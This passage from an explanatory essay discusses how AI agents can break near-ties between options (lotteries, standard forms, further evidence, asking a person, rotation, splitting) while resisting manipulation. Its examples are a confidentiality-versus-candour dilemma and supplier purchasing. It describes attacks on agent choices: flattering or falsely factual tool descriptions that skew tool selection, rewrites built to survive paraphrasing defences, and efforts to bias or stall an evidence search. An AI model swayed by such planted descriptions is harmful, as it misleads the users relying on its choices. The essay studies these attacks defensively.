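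*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested this on two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, which had to choose between two tools. In some cases, a numerical limit prevented the tool with the flattering description from doing the job. One task, for example, was to email 120 people, but the praised tool could email only three. With ordinary prose descriptions, nano chose the capable tool 49 per cent of the time. When a list of fields replaced the prose and the praise, nano chose the capable tool 88 per cent of the time, and mini's rate rose from 89 to 100 per cent. Most of nano's improvement came from weakening the effect of praise, since it chose correctly 84 per cent of the time when the prose contained no praise. Wang singled out the numerical limits only after seeing the data, so these results need confirmation.

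Even when the tools were described by fields alone, nano chose the tool in one position 20 percentage points more often than the tool in the other. A standard form therefore works best when the choices are also averaged over different orders of the tools.

Warning the agent about advertising was much less effective. In an exploratory test of five models, a warning that some tools came from commercial partners clearly changed the choices of only one model. Labelling the promoted tool "Sponsored" reduced its share of choices by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the models, but an attacker has no reason to add that label to its own tool.

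Attackers can respond by replacing praise with false facts. Sneh and colleagues told the model that wrote ToolTweak's descriptions to express its bias as factual-sounding claims that would survive a paraphrasing defence. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) warns that a faithful rewrite may preserve invented capabilities, while a more aggressive rewrite may erase real differences between options. For example, if the assistant's standard form has no field for urgency, the rewrite could omit that the colleague is about to send the figure to a client.

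### Gathering more evidence

More evidence can show that one of two seemingly equal options is better, but the amount needed grows quickly as the gap between them shrinks. The assistant's scores originally differed by 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.07 on that difference. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 50 times as much evidence of the same kind. One well-chosen question, such as how the colleague will use the figure, may be far more useful than many repeated measurements.

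Further research is also worthwhile only if it costs less than the loss it would prevent. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two suppliers for a $500 part, and one offer is worth $10 more than the other, but the buyer doesn't know which. A fair draw loses $5 on average, so finding out which is better is worth no more than $5. Research is worth nothing if the offers are equal, and it can't settle a conflict between values that have no common scale.

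An attacker can manipulate a search for more evidence by supplying evidence for one side, withholding evidence for the other or prolonging the search. For example, a user who is embarrassed and wants to keep a colleague uninformed gets what they want for as long as the assistant investigates. Before reading the attacker's message, the assistant should therefore set a deadline and decide which sources to consult.

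### Asking the person responsible

An agent can hand a close decision to a person who has the authority to make it and may know things the agent doesn't. That person can also explain the choice and take responsibility for it.

Asking a person to settle each tie takes time and attention. If a purchasing agent meets 100 ties a month and each takes someone five minutes, that person spends more than eight hours a month choosing between equally good suppliers. People who have to settle many ties may also start approving whichever option comes first.

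Framing can sway the person too, as the ballot research shows. An attacker may lobby them directly or influence the agent's summary of the options. The agent should describe the options in neutral language and let an ordinary program shuffle their order. But *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* found that ballot design could still affect the rankings when the order was fully random.

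### Taking turns and dividing

When similar decisions recur, the options can take turns. If five suppliers take turns, each receives exactly 20 of every 100 orders. With a lottery, each would receive 20 on average but could easily receive anywhere from 12 to 28.

Taking turns is fair and easy to check, but everyone can see whose turn is next. An employee who favours the fifth supplier can hold back a large order until its turn comes, and a supplier can prepare for a turn it knows it will get. Shuffling the five suppliers before each round makes this harder, but someone who knows the earlier results can guess the next winner correctly about 46 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent if each draw is separate. Taking turns also requires the agent to keep a record of past decisions.

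Taking turns works badly for the assistant, because telling the previous colleague about an error at once does nothing for the next colleague, who has to wait.

If the options are divisible, the agent may not have to choose just one. The buyer could split an order for 100 parts equally among the five suppliers. More flattering wording then gains a supplier nothing unless it pushes rivals out of the near-equal band. Registering under several names still helps, as it does in a lottery. The buyer may also lose a bulk discount and has to deal with five deliveries.

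The assistant could tell the colleague that the figure needs checking, without revealing the draft. This achieves most of what candour is for and preserves most of the confidentiality, and it may score well above both original options.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Attacker's remaining influence | Predictability | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal lottery | Pushing options into or out of the band, adding copies | Known odds, unknown result | A secure draw, some worse choices | Every entry can win, even a poor one |
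| Fixed order of priority | Choosing a place in the order, pushing past the edge of the band | High | Very low | The same option wins every tie |
| Averaging over orders | Wording and false claims | Moderate | Several passes, or a modified model | Leaves real ties unbroken |
| Standard form | False or selective facts | Moderate | Rewriting every option | Can erase real differences |
| More evidence | Supplying, withholding or delaying evidence | Low until the search ends | Time and money | No help when options are truly equal |
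| Asking a person | Persuading that person | Depends on the person | Attention and delay | The person may be unavailable or biased |
| Taking turns | Timing the decisions | Very high | A record of past decisions | Needs many similar decisions |
| Dividing | Adding copies, pushing rivals out of the band | High | Lost discounts, extra work | Many choices are indivisible |

Averaging and a standard form are applied before scoring, so an agent can use both and still settle any remaining ties by lottery. Using them also makes it harder to push an option across the edge of the band.

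### When a lottery is a poor choice

Similar scores don't justify a random draw when one option is irreversible. Suppose an agent scores deleting an old database at 0.71 and archiving it at 0.70. If archiving was a mistake, the agent can delete the database later, but it can't archive a database it has already deleted. Unless the scores already reflect this, archiving is worth more than 0.70 and the agent should choose it outright.

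The same applies when one option is much riskier. If it causes serious harm once in 1,000 uses, 10,000 draws at even odds will lead to about five such harms. An average score can hide this danger, so the agent should check for it separately, using facts that the attacker can't rewrite.

A lottery is also inappropriate when somebody has the right to decide. A buyer who prefers a local supplier doesn't have to prove that it is better, and an agent that draws lots anyway takes the decision away from its user. When the person entitled to choose states a preference openly, the agent should treat it as an instruction.

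Past commitments can matter even if the options are otherwise equal. A supplier may have bought machinery to fill promised follow-up orders. An assistant that has always told its user about errors first may have led people to share drafts they would otherwise have kept private. If its developer switches to a lottery, it should announce the change beforehand so that nobody mistakenly relies on the old practice.

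Finally, separate draws work badly when several agents must make the same choice. For example, two agents may be buying parts that fit together only if they come from the same supplier. If each agent draws independently from the same five suppliers, the parts will match 20 per cent of the time. With three agents, this falls to 4 per cent. The agents can avoid the problem by using the same fixed order or by sharing the result of a single draw.

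### The assistant and the suppliers

Several of these conditions apply to the conflict between candour and confidentiality. The assistant can't take back what it tells the colleague, but if it tells the user first, it can still tell the colleague later. The user also has some right to decide who learns about the draft, and may have shared it on the understanding that it would stay private.

Asking the user may therefore be better than drawing lots, but it isn't neutral, because the user learns about the error before the colleague does. To limit the harm to the colleague, the assistant could say that it will warn the colleague in ten minutes unless the user does so sooner. The user can then decide how the colleague hears about the error, but can't use a persuasive message to prevent the warning. If the matter is urgent, the assistant should warn the colleague at once.

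The assistant could also ask the user for a fixed order of priority during setup, before there is an error to be embarrassed about. The user has a right to set that order and would know what to expect, though an employer might limit the choice to protect colleagues. The assistant would then use a lottery only as a last resort, when it has no such instruction, can't reach the user in time and can't give a partial warning.

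For the five suppliers, a draw takes little effort and is usually appropriate. A poor choice does little harm, and the buyer can correct it with the next order. The rate of attempted influence probably exceeds the break-even rate. Asking a manager about each order would waste time, and splitting each order could cost more than it saves. The buyer can put the catalogue entries into a standard form, remove any supplier that can't deliver, and draw among those that remain near-equal.
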